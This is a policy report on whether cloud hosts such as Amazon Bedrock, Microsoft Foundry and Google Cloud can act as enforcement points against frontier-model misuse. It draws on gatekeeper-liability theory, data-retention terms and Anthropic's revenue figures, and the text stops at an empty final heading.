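# Cloud model platforms as enforcement points for frontier AI safety

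## How frontier models reach customers through cloud platforms

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies train them, including OpenAI, which makes GPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both companies sell access to their models directly and through the catalogues of the three largest cloud companies: Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry, and Google's platform, which most people still know as Vertex AI. Google renamed it the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play*.

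A business that already rents computing from a cloud company can add a frontier model to the same account and pay for it on the same monthly bill. Many do, so a large share of the people who use the most capable models reach them through a few cloud platforms. These platforms might be a good place to enforce rules against dangerous uses if they check their customers and can cut them off. But when one company trains a model, a second runs it and a third builds a product on it, a failure may end up being no company's responsibility. Weighing these two points takes some knowledge of how the platforms deliver models, which differs from platform to platform and changed considerably during 2026.

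### The parties

Training a model produces a set of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, a process called inference. Most businesses use models without handling the weights. Their software sends text to someone else's servers through an API (application programming interface, a fixed format for one program to make requests of another) and gets text back.

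The developer is the company that trains the model, and the host is the cloud company whose platform offers it. The customer holds the account and the contract. The end user types the request, often into a product that the customer built. In most of this report, Amazon, Microsoft and Google (the hyperscalers) appear as hosts, though all three also develop their own models.

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, explains why these roles need separating. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The other compute thresholds that Ansari surveys also apply to training, where the developer is the obvious party to regulate, and none of these thresholds imposes obligations on inference. But the company that serves a model at inference is often not the one that trained it, and the user is a third party.

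Developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that name dangerous capabilities, such as serious help with biological weapons, and the safeguards the developer will apply once a model reaches them. Microsoft and Amazon each published one in February 2025, so both have their own frameworks while also hosting models covered by other developers' frameworks.

### One request, step by step

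Suppose a claims handler at an insurance company types a question into software that a small vendor built on Claude, which the vendor buys through Bedrock. The claims handler is the end user, the vendor is the customer, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, is the host.

The vendor's server adds its own instructions to the question and sends both to Bedrock with the vendor's AWS credentials. AWS checks the credentials and whether the account may use the requested model. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, AWS sets access criteria separately for each model, with several Claude models open to every Bedrock customer and the restricted Mythos models available only after verification.

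Inference then happens on servers that AWS runs. AWS's *Data protection* explains that the developer delivers the model and AWS makes a full copy inside a "Model Deployment Account". AWS owns these accounts, one for each developer in each region, and the developer cannot enter them. Anthropic therefore sees neither the logs nor the claims handler's question. AWS's own staff do not simply watch the traffic either. According to OpenAI's guide to Bedrock, AWS operators have no technical means of signing in to the machines that run inference on the newer of the platform's two entry points. AWS can, however, run classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of abuse.

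Which prompts and outputs AWS keeps depends on the model. It keeps none for Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Fable 5, the more capable model that Anthropic released in June 2026, AWS keeps all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days, and reviews it automatically. The vendor can keep logs too, and Anthropic recommends, but does not require, that it keep at least the last 30 days of activity so that it can investigate misuse.

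The output travels back through the vendor's server to the claims handler's screen. AWS bills the vendor, and the vendor bills the insurer.

Either the vendor or AWS could have stopped this exchange. The vendor can close the claims handler's login. AWS can suspend the vendor's access to one model, or to all of Bedrock, if the vendor breaks the terms or fails to answer AWS's questions about its use. AWS sends those questions to the email address on the vendor's account, so it knows the vendor but probably knows nothing about the claims handler. Anthropic cannot cut off access itself inside AWS's accounts, so on this description it would have to act through AWS.

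### Four routes

Instead of using a model that the host runs, the vendor could have bought the same model through a service that the developer runs and the host sells. AWS has offered one, Claude Platform on AWS, since May 2026 (InfoQ, 2026). The vendor would still use AWS credentials and pay through AWS, which handles the identity and billing records. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, the AWS gateway only identifies the caller and forwards the request to Anthropic, which runs the model and processes the prompts under its own data terms. Each response includes two reference numbers, one for AWS's support staff and one for Anthropic's.

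Here either AWS or Anthropic can block access, AWS by refusing the credentials and Anthropic by refusing the request. Anthropic already refuses requests for routine reasons. It sets the rate limits, and calls fail once a customer's monthly spending reaches the cap for its tier.

Where a service runs does not reliably show who operates it. For customer workspaces created since 18 September 2026, Anthropic operates this service on AWS infrastructure, so prompts from those workspaces are on Amazon's hardware. For older workspaces, Anthropic may process requests elsewhere.

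Direct access, the third route, takes the host out of the sale. The vendor opens an account with Anthropic or OpenAI, and that one company runs the model, sends the bill and can close the account. (It may well rent its servers from a hyperscaler, but the customer has no dealings with the landlord.)

The fourth route is for open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download. When a customer runs such a model on its own machines, no one else receives its prompts or can turn the model off. Ansari therefore treats local use as a gap in coverage, where controls that depend on a platform lose their force. The gap comes from the customer's choice to run the model itself, because the same model can also be available through a host. AWS's *OpenAI* lists gpt-oss-120b among the models on Bedrock. A customer who buys it there depends on AWS's servers, and AWS can suspend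 its access, although AWS exempts the gpt-oss models from the 30-day retention that it applies to OpenAI's closed models.

A business can use several routes at once. Signing up for the Claude Platform on AWS always creates a new, separate Anthropic account, even if the customer already has one. Anthropic describes switching between its own API, Bedrock and the AWS-sold platform as a sensible precaution against outages. A customer that loses access on one route may therefore keep it on the others, unless the companies share information.

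### Who runs what on each platform

Claude is available on Amazon through both of the first two routes. OpenAI's closed models arrived more recently. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 became generally available on 1 June 2026, according to AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026), and Bedrock now also offers GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. AWS runs all of these OpenAI models and manages access, routing and billing. Under ordinary retention settings, it shares no content with OpenAI.

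The rules on who may read a Bedrock customer's prompts have changed twice since the beginning of June 2026. An early-June edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* promised fully automated monitoring with no human review, though AWS reserved the right to share classifier metrics with developers. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) then reported that customers who wanted to use the newly released Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people read them. AWS's *Data retention* now describes that sharing setting as a legacy option that no longer causes any sharing. Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access to the Fable models, and AWS staff now do that review. Some large customers are exempt until the end of 2026, with none of their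 data retained.

Anthropic still requires review, but the reviewers now work for AWS. Customers worried about confidentiality will probably prefer this. People who want developers to learn how their models are misused have more reason to worry, because Anthropic no longer receives the text that AWS keeps because of Anthropic's rule.

Microsoft's platform works differently for Claude. Until June 2026 Claude was in preview there and ran only on Anthropic's infrastructure, as a mid-June edition of Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* shows. General availability added a second option, which Microsoft advertises as "hosted on Azure", its cloud. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* describes this option more exactly in a heading, "Run Claude in Azure, operated by Anthropic". Under both options Anthropic operates the service and Microsoft bills the customer.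 Anthropic also remains the seller, according to Microsoft documentation that Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported.

InfoQ (2026) reported that Microsoft's documentation in July 2026 allowed flagged prompts to leave Azure for review by Anthropic's safety team. Under the current terms in Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, flagged text from the Azure-hosted option stays on Azure hardware, while data such as classifier scores and customer identifiers goes to Anthropic's systems. Anthropic does the review in both versions. The Azure-hosted option covers only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. Customers must use Anthropic's infrastructure for Fable and Mythos, the models that raise the hardest safety questions.

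OpenAI's models in Foundry follow the host-run pattern. Microsoft has run them itself since it opened its Azure OpenAI Service, before the changes of 2026, and sells them as "Azure Direct Models". A respondent on Microsoft's question forum noted in May 2026 that this class does not include Claude. The entry for OpenAI's models in the table below is somewhat less certain than the entries for Claude.

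Google, like Amazon, offers Claude by both routes, which Google Cloud labels "Google managed" and "Anthropic managed". In the first, Google operates the service, sets the quotas, sends the invoice and governs the data, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. Google also decides when to retire a model and may choose a different date from Anthropic's, as AWS may on Bedrock, whereas Foundry follows Anthropic's retirement dates. In the second, customers use Google credentials to reach Anthropic's own platform and pay through Google, and inference again runs on Google's hardware, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*.

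Google recently added OpenAI's models to its catalogue. In a monthly round-up, Google Cloud claims to be the only hyperscaler with "all three leading closed source LLMs", but it does not specify who runs the OpenAI models in its entry on them.

The table gives the position as of November 2026. In each row where the operator is clear, that company also processes the prompts.

| Offering | Route | Runs the model and processes prompts | Bills the customer | Can switch a customer off directly |
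|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Host-run | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Developer-run, sold by host | Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic or AWS |
| OpenAI models on Amazon Bedrock | Host-run | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry (both options) | Developer-run, sold by host | Anthropic | Microsoft | Anthropic or Microsoft |
| OpenAI models in Microsoft Foundry | Host-run | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
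| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Host-run | Google | Google | Google |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Developer-run, sold by host | Anthropic | Google | Anthropic or Google |
| OpenAI models on Google Cloud | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The last column is partly inferred from who controls the credentials and the servers. It covers only technical control. A developer may also have a contractual right to make a host act, and a government may be able to order either one to act.

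### The chain of contracts

The claims handler has no agreement with Anthropic or AWS and is bound only by the terms between her employer and the vendor. AWS makes the vendor responsible for what its end users type, so a company that may have a few dozen employees must control those users.

The vendor's contracts depend on which route it uses. On Bedrock, it contracts with AWS and needs no account with Anthropic. The developer's rules still apply to the vendor because the model comes with the developer's licence. For example, AWS's *GPT-5.5*, the Bedrock page for that OpenAI model, links to a licence agreement and terms of use. AWS also reserves the right to look for breaches of a developer's policies as well as its own. On the Claude Platform on AWS, the vendor accepts both companies' terms and fills in a form for Anthropic with its name, country, type of organisation and intended use. Anthropic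 therefore starts with information about the customer that the Bedrock route does not require it to have.

The companies keep most of the remaining contract, between host and developer, private, but public documentation shows some of its effects. Anthropic can require human review of Fable traffic on servers it is not allowed to access. AWS decides on requests for zero retention "in coordination with the model provider". A Bedrock customer can raise its quota to 5 million input tokens (fragments of words) per minute without further approval from Anthropic, which implies that Anthropic has some say over higher quotas.

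## What an enforcement point is, and the argument that cloud platforms are one

An enforcement point is a party other than the wrongdoer that can detect or stop a breach by controlling something the wrongdoer needs. Legal scholars have long studied a closely related idea, which they call gatekeeping. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined when the law should impose liability on private parties who can disrupt other people's misconduct by withholding their cooperation. The standard example is accountants and lawyers with fraudulent clients. *Reluctant Guardians* (2015) points out that these professionals exist mainly to provide services for a fee, not to catch wrongdoers. The same is true of cloud companies, which host models to sell them.

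A gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense must be able to disrupt misconduct. "Enforcement point" is a slightly broader term because it also covers a party that can only detect a breach and report it.

### Testing the definition

Suppose a fraudster publishes a fake banking app that steals passwords. The app store that lists it did not write it, can inspect it before listing it, and can remove it later. If the victims' phones accept apps only from that store, the fraudster needs the listing, and the store is clearly an enforcement point. If the phones accept apps from any website, removing the app from the store may only inconvenience him. If the store had published the fake app itself, it would be the wrongdoer, and someone else would have to enforce the rules against it.

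The fraudster also needs electricity. His supplier could stop the fraud by disconnecting his building, but it cannot see what he uses the power for, and his neighbours would lose power too. The supplier still meets the definition of an enforcement point, provided the police tell it which building to disconnect. The definition therefore includes some parties that should not be asked to enforce a rule because they would do it too clumsily.

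Whether a firm that leases AI chips is a useful enforcement point depends on the rule. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) assessed what such firms could do for regulators with existing technology. A firm can easily close a customer's account, and its billing records let it estimate how much computing the customer has used. It generally cannot tell which model the customer is running, because that would require looking at the customer's private code or data. The firm is therefore a promising enforcement point for a rule requiring government approval of very large training runs, but it is poorly placed to enforce a rule against using a model to write phishing emails.

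Whether a cloud platform is an enforcement point depends on the rule and on who might break it.

### Kraakman's four conditions

Kraakman set a higher bar for holding gatekeepers liable. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes his four conditions, which in plainer words are:

1. The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that authorities can practically impose on wrongdoers do not deter it.
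2. Gatekeepers have too little private incentive to prevent it, or none.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever wrongdoers would prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

The internet has been a hard test of all four. Direct penalties often failed on the first online services because the people who posted defamatory messages were hard to find and probably could not have paid damages. Their targets sued the services instead.

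Private incentives matter because a gatekeeper with good commercial reasons to keep wrongdoers out may not also need a legal duty. American courts and legislatures assumed that online platforms had such reasons, and gave them immunity partly on that basis. Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that this reasoning was bad economics and that market incentives are not enough.

Online piracy shows why the wrongdoer's alternatives matter. According to Cortés, of Palermo University in Buenos Aires, pirates are the first users to leave when YouTube polices copyright, and they find other outlets. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company whose file-sharing software people used to infringe copyright. According to Zittrain, the ruling had no practical effect on the distribution or use of such software, and the newest programs often had no central service that a court could shut down.

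The condition about cost is easy to underrate because a badly designed rule can discourage detection. In 1991 a court ruled for CompuServe, an online service, because it believed the company could not screen what subscribers uploaded. In 1995 another court treated a rival, Prodigy, more harshly because Prodigy did screen messages, to keep its service suitable for families. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might now prefer to screen less. Congress later overrode the decision, but a cloud host that was liable only for misuse it knew about would have a similar reason to store fewer prompts and read less of what it stored.

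Kraakman also took into account harm to innocent third parties. If AWS suspends a software vendor by mistake, the vendor's clients lose the service too. Even where all the conditions seem to hold, a regulator has to compare gatekeeper liability with pursuing only the wrongdoer. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only if, combined with direct liability, it deters wrongdoing more cost-effectively than other regimes, and that this is very hard to establish.

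Gatekeepers can also do different jobs. Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who report misconduct to the authorities, from bouncers, who turn people away on simple criteria, and chaperones, who know their clients well enough to monitor and influence what they do. An accountant can be a chaperone. A cloud host with very many customers will mostly be a bouncer, though it may come to know its biggest customers well.

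### What a compute provider can do

Heim and colleagues applied this reasoning to compute providers, the firms that own data centres and rent out their chips. They compared these firms with airlines, which must check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board. Their proposal mainly concerns training. They estimate that a training run large enough to trigger reporting under the US rules of the time would need about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. Very few customers can rent that much, and a provider would almost certainly notice one that did.

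Heim and colleagues assigned compute providers four roles. As a **securer**, a provider protects the model's weights and the developer's other secrets from theft, with guards and locks on the building and access controls on the network. They thought that current measures, combined with good practice by the customer, would probably stop opportunistic thieves but not a well-resourced group working for a state.

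As a **record keeper**, the provider keeps records of who its customers are and how much computing they use. Providers already collect most of this information for billing. Regulators can use these records to follow trends, connect a training run to a real company, and investigate after an incident.

A **verifier** checks whether customers are who they claim to be and whether their declarations match what the hardware is doing. It can do some of this without reading code, because training and inference leave different patterns in chip use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues cite research in which classifiers distinguished ten types of AI workload with 95% accuracy. They warn that the researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, under more controlled conditions than a commercial data centre would have, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an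 innocent customer to a regulator.

Finally, an **enforcer** refuses, slows or stops a customer's computing. Heim and colleagues were right to keep this separate from verification, because a provider might act on intelligence from the police without having detected anything itself, or might detect a violation and leave the response to a regulator.

Much of this was a proposal for new law. Heim and colleagues noted that no US authority explicitly required a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later be misused. The US government has since revoked the executive order they based their main example on.

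### From leasing chips to serving a model

Bedrock and its competitors offer ready-made models. Heim and colleagues excluded such services from their definition of a compute provider, but allowed that the four capacities might help there too. Ansari argues that the capacities do apply to these services in principle, because the companies that allocate training clusters also serve inference requests. But he adds that nobody has worked out how this would work in practice. A training customer is typically a large, identifiable company that commits to a long job, whereas inference requests are small, arrive in huge numbers, and often come from other software.

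Security carries over almost unchanged where the host runs the model, because the host then holds a copy that thieves might want.

Record keeping carries over too, but the records are less useful. Computing use is a reasonable warning sign in training, because training the most capable models takes an enormous amount, but it is a poor warning sign of misuse. One question about a pathogen may matter more than a month of automated customer service while using a tiny fraction of the computing. High volume can still reveal some kinds of abuse, such as bulk spam.

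Verification changes the most, and in some ways it becomes easier. A firm that leases chips normally cannot tell which model a customer is running, but a firm that hosts the model knows which one it is because it loaded it. The text of each request also passes through the host's servers, where classifiers can score it.

Using that text raises privacy problems, though. Heim and colleagues' scheme intruded fairly little on privacy because it covered a few large companies and relied mostly on billing and hardware data. They considered it unacceptable for providers to look directly at customers' code and data. But a host that looks for misuse has to examine what people type, using either software or human reviewers. Ansari notes that this makes the privacy obstacles greater for hosting than for training.

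The number of requests also makes errors harder to manage. If a host served 10 million harmless requests a day and its classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would raise 10,000 false alarms a day, with any real cases mixed in. A provider can phone the customer about a suspicious training run, but no host could do that for every flagged request.

A host that runs the model can still close an account as easily as before, and it can also withdraw that one model or block a single request. But it has less time to act. A large training run takes weeks or months, which leaves time to ask questions and consult a regulator, while an answer to a prompt takes seconds, so the host must either block a harmful answer automatically or act after the user has received it.

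Evading checks on how a model is used probably also takes fewer resources than evading checks on training. Heim and colleagues worried that developers would split a training run among several providers to stay below a reporting threshold, but that still takes a great deal of hardware at each provider. Someone who wants harmful answers can spread short questions over many fake accounts, a threat Ansari's analysis includes.

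Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules at inference, and found that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial use. But those fifteen are ready only against users of low to medium capability, and only if the company serving the model cooperates. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that served the model itself. Where Amazon, Microsoft or Google runs the model, the tools therefore depend on that company's cooperation.

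A customer who retrains a model may remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but Ansari finds that controls outside the model, such as those on the platform, can survive retraining. Suspending an account works just as well when the customer has modified the model.

### The leverage argument

The leverage argument is the claim that concentrated distribution makes hosts effective enforcement points. It has four premises:

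1. Much of the access to frontier models passes through a few hosts.
2. Those hosts can detect breaches and act on them.
3. Parties that a host cuts off cannot readily go elsewhere.
4. Hosts have reason to act when safety requires it, and not otherwise.

If all four premises are true, a regulator, or a developer that wanted its rules enforced, could reach a large number of users by dealing with three companies. The premises and the conclusion are all matters of degree. For example, hosts that handled half of all access and caught half of all misuse might still be worth enlisting.

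The last premise only appears to contradict Kraakman. He would impose liability only where gatekeepers lack sufficient private reasons to act, while the leverage argument depends on hosts having sufficient reasons, which need not be private. A host might act to protect its reputation, to meet a contractual obligation to a developer, or to avoid a regulator's fine. If commercial reasons are enough, Kraakman's condition for liability is not met, but the leverage argument is stronger because hosts will act without a new law. If they are not enough, the argument depends on whether lawmakers can supply the missing reason without imposing too great a burden.

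The words "and not otherwise" are there because a host can also enforce too much. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes firms that write inspection rights into their contracts and must pressure or punish the third parties they catch breaking the rules. The article treats this as a promising tool for regulators who lack resources, but warns that bad design would create an "expansive area of unaccountable authority". A cloud company that could remove any customer or developer just by citing safety would have that kind of authority.

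### Customers and developers as targets

A host could use its position against a customer who misuses a model or against a developer who breaks a safety commitment. These tasks differ so much that a host's success at one is weak evidence that it would succeed at the other.

Suppose a fraud ring uses Claude through Bedrock to write scam messages. AWS needs to recognise the pattern in the ring's requests. It can then suspend the account, losing the fees of only one customer among many. Anthropic presumably wants the account suspended too, since the ring has also broken Anthropic's rules.

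Suppose that a developer releases a model without the safeguards that its own safety framework promised. The developer can no longer be the enforcement point, because it is the one that broke the promise. A host could threaten to remove the model from its catalogue or, if it also leases chips to the developer, to withhold computing. But the host would need to know what the developer tested and what it left out, and customers' prompts will not reveal much of that. The host could run its own tests on the finished model, but it could not easily find out whether the developer had kept its promises during training. Heim and colleagues found that, without access to code and data, a provider cannot check details such as whether a developer ran a particular evaluation.

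Acting on the knowledge would also do more damage. Delisting a popular model takes it away from every customer who built on it, most of whom did nothing wrong, and the host loses the sales. Many hosts also have a financial stake in the developers they supply. Heim and colleagues observe that closely linked providers and developers have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting, because both gain from rapid progress.

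Kraakman's condition about direct penalties supports the same conclusion. Misusers may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, which is the classic case for enlisting a gatekeeper. Frontier developers, however, are a few well-known companies that governments can regulate directly. A host's leverage over developers would matter most where governments have failed to do so. But in that situation the law probably does not require the host to act either, so any action would depend on the host's willingness or its contract with the developer.

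A host has less leverage over customers when it only sells a model that the developer runs, as Microsoft does with Claude in Foundry, because the host does not process the prompts that would reveal misuse. It can still pressure the developer by threatening to stop selling the model.

### What would count against each premise

**Concentration.** Figures showing that most use of frontier models goes through direct access would count against this premise. Even a high share for the hosts would be misleading if the riskiest users mostly used other routes, as Cortés's pirates do. Sales figures can also mislead, because a host may bill for traffic that the developer processes, in which case the host sees little of what the customer is doing. A host's leverage over a developer is best measured by the share of the developer's revenue that the host could take away.

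Evidence against hosts' ability to detect misuse and act on it would include cases where serious misuse ran through a host for months until a victim, a journalist or the developer noticed it. But known cases are a biased sample because they exclude misuse that nobody detected. Researchers could run a better test by imitating known patterns of misuse from ordinary-looking accounts, with the host's permission, and counting how many the host flagged. They would also need to count false alarms, since a host could catch all misuse by flagging every account. Hosts' leverage over developers would be in serious doubt if hosts regularly learned of a developer's broken commitments from the news, or if their contracts prevented them from acting once they knew.

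**Lack of alternatives.** This premise would be weaker if suspended customers commonly regained access within days through a new account, another host or the developer's own service. When there are several hosts, how easily customers can return depends partly on whether the hosts cooperate. *Multiple Gatekeepers* makes a similar point about securities fraud, where one gatekeeper's power to deter can depend on what the others do, and splitting the work among them leaves gaps. The diffusion argument, the main rival to the leverage argument, starts from gaps like these. Customers could also move to a country with looser rules, as Heim and colleagues feared would happen with training, or download an open-weight model. How much that last option matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind those on the platforms. Even a small lag may matter a lot to someone who needs the best model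 for a difficult cyberattack, though it would make almost no difference to a fraudster.

Kraakman wanted gatekeepers to prevent misconduct reliably, whatever the alternatives. The leverage argument requires less here, only that wrongdoers cannot *readily* switch, so delay and expense support it even when determined wrongdoers eventually get through. The case of a developer that lost a host would need a separate test of whether its customers followed it to another route or chose a different model from the same catalogue.

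**Reasons to act.** Evidence that hosts enforce too little or too much could count against this premise. Hosts might keep serving lucrative customers after clear warnings, or relax their rules when a competitor does. They might also cite safety when removing a rival's model or an unpopular customer, without being able to show any breach. The most informative evidence would be comparisons, such as whether a host treats a small customer and a very large one alike after similar violations. Government-ordered cut-offs are less useful because they are good evidence that a host can act quickly but reveal very little about what it would have done without the order.

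## How much access passes through the platforms, and what goes around them

The best figures on concentration come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. Sales through Google, Amazon and Microsoft made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

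Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), which draws on a confidential draft of the prospectus, gives the share for the years between as 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. The share then barely grew, to 48% in the first half of 2026, even though the 2026 figure includes Microsoft and the 2025 figure covers only Amazon and Google. Cloud sales still rose quickly, from about $2.16 billion in all of 2025 to about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026. The second figure is 48% of the $16.3 billion in total revenue that Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) report for that half in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*.

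Press accounts disagree about which period the 48% covers. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* gives it as January to September. The first half of the year seems more likely, because Anthropic didn't publish its third-quarter revenue until 2 November, in an amended prospectus that Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* describes. But the October version already contained some nine-month figures about customers, so ITPro could be right. If it is, the cloud sales behind the 48% would be about $16 billion.

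The definition matters more. Anthropic counts the full price customers pay, including the hosts' cut, which Reuters estimates at 16 cents per dollar in 2025. If Anthropic left out a cut of that size, the cloud share would fall to about 44%. The full price is the better measure here because it reflects what customers spend on each route.

The 48% probably overstates how much the hosts can monitor, because it presumably includes Claude in Foundry and the Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs itself. Reuters reports that Anthropic contracts directly with the customers it reaches through the clouds. That is a good description of the Claude Platform on AWS but not of Bedrock, whose customers contract with AWS. Without separate figures for the two kinds of sale, 48% is best treated as an upper limit on the paid use of Claude that the three hosts could monitor.

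Most of the rest presumably comes from direct access, where Anthropic can close accounts itself. So Anthropic and the three hosts could together refuse nearly every paying customer of Claude, but the hosts alone could refuse only customers who account for about half of the spending.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI filed its own prospectus confidentially in June 2026, and an equivalent share for its models does not appear to be public. The closest substitute comes from a dispute about its total revenue. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains why two figures were circulating, $50 billion and $70 billion a year. When a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the host's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. According to Mills's sources, the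 $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue using Anthropic's method.

If that is right, the extra $20 billion would be money that the partners keep, and the $50 billion would already include OpenAI's share of the same sales. Partner sales at full price would then be at least $20 billion out of $70 billion, or 29%.

But Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* explains the $70 billion differently. It reports that OpenAI told investors its revenue had grown by 70%, and that investors applied this growth rate to an August figure of $40 billion, which gives $68 billion. If so, the gap is not evidence about partner sales, and the 29% deserves little weight.

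*Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft earned $10 billion of revenue from its dealings with OpenAI in the quarter to September, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Much of this was presumably OpenAI's own bill for computing. The figure shows how much Microsoft depends on OpenAI, but not how many of OpenAI's customers come through Microsoft.

Google doesn't publish this share for its Gemini models, and the figure would mean something different if it did, because Google trains Gemini and sells it on its own cloud. A Gemini customer there has direct access in this report's sense, and no separate host can step in if Google fails to act. The premise that a few hosts carry much of the traffic therefore rests mainly on one developer, for which it is about half true.

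### What sales figures leave out

Revenue depends more on the amount of computing used than on the number of users. ITPro reports that 83% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, so a company running automated jobs all night may bring in more than thousands of employees asking occasional questions. Spending is also very uneven. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the nine months to September, according to Muppidi and Hirsch. Financial Express reports that around 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million over twelve months, out of more than 11,900 that brought in at least $100,000. A host could therefore account for half the revenue but a much larger or smaller share of the end users.

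The figures are even less informative about risk. Some of Anthropic's revenue may come from distillation, in which another developer uses a model's outputs to help train its own. Anthropic has been trying to limit this, but the amended prospectus gave no further detail on how much revenue distillation brings in, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Outsiders also cannot tell whether distillation happens mostly through the hosts or around them. Anthropic and the hosts could partly clarify this by publishing how many accounts they suspend on each route and why.

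### Ways around a host

Suppose AWS suspends a fraud ring that was using Claude to write scam messages. The ring can then try to get access through Microsoft or Google. Its success depends on whether AWS tells anyone what it found and whether the ring applies under the same name.

Switching to another host after a refusal is a fairly new option for OpenAI's models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft's alliance fractures as cloud exclusivity deal ends* reports that Microsoft had exclusive rights to the models until the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026. The change let Amazon and Google sell the models too, so a refusal by any one host became less of an obstacle.

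It also produced some evidence that legitimate customers are reluctant to change hosts. In an April memo to staff, OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote that the Microsoft partnership had limited OpenAI's ability to reach businesses where they already were, which for many was Bedrock. She called demand for the new Amazon offering "frankly staggering", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Touts Amazon Partnership in Shift Away From Microsoft* (2026). If businesses moved easily between clouds, those on Bedrock would have gone to Microsoft for OpenAI's models instead of waiting for Amazon to offer them. Dresser was promoting a new deal to her own staff, so she may have overstated the demand. Still, Anthropic's prospectus similarly describes its partners' reach as hard for any one organisation to replicate.

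The fraud ring can also go to Anthropic directly, and Anthropic would probably recognise it only if AWS had passed on its details. Going direct may be easy for large legitimate customers, because many of them already deal with Anthropic. Financial Express reports that in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of the customers spending at least $100,000 a year used both the Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for software developers, and at least one of Anthropic's own applications, up from around 30% at the end of 2025.

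The ring can instead switch to a competing developer's model, which may write scam messages just as well, since they do not require the best model available. AWS can prevent the ring from using other models on Bedrock by suspending its account from the whole platform rather than from Claude alone, but it cannot block access to another developer's own service.

Smaller clouds are a limited alternative to the major platforms. They cannot offer Claude to the ring unless Anthropic supplies the model, though they can rent the ring hardware to run an open-weight model. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* names two smaller clouds, Nscale and Lambda, as suppliers that rent chips to Anthropic. Their supply would matter if a hyperscaler ever threatened to withhold computing from Anthropic.

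The last two ways use somebody else's account. A reseller buys access in its own name and passes on requests from people the host doesn't know. The small vendor that sells software to an insurer legitimately does something similar, so a host cannot treat every intermediary as suspect. If AWS suspends a reseller, it cuts off all the reseller's clients, and the fraudsters among them look for another reseller. With a stolen account, the ring uses a real customer's credentials and the victim gets the bill. The host's earlier checks on the victim help the ring, because its requests seem to come from a customer who passed them. When the host suspends the account, the victim loses the service too, and the ring can continue once it has another set of credentials.

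These obstacles probably slow honest customers more than dishonest ones. The vendor has built software around Bedrock, tested it and promised its clients that their data will stay in a certain place, so moving might take weeks. The fraud ring, which expects to lose accounts, only has to paste the same instructions into a new one. According to a Zapier poll of 500 US executives, reported by ITPro, 47% of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI vendor shut off its service the next day. The poll asked about vendors rather than hosts, and Zapier has an interest in the subject because it sells automation software, but the answers suggest that even a brief loss of access can hurt a business that did nothing wrong.

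A developer or a host still receives the request and could refuse it in all these cases except the open-weight model on rented hardware. Better cooperation between those companies could narrow the gaps, but it would do little about a model the ring runs itself.

### Open-weight models and the length of a denial

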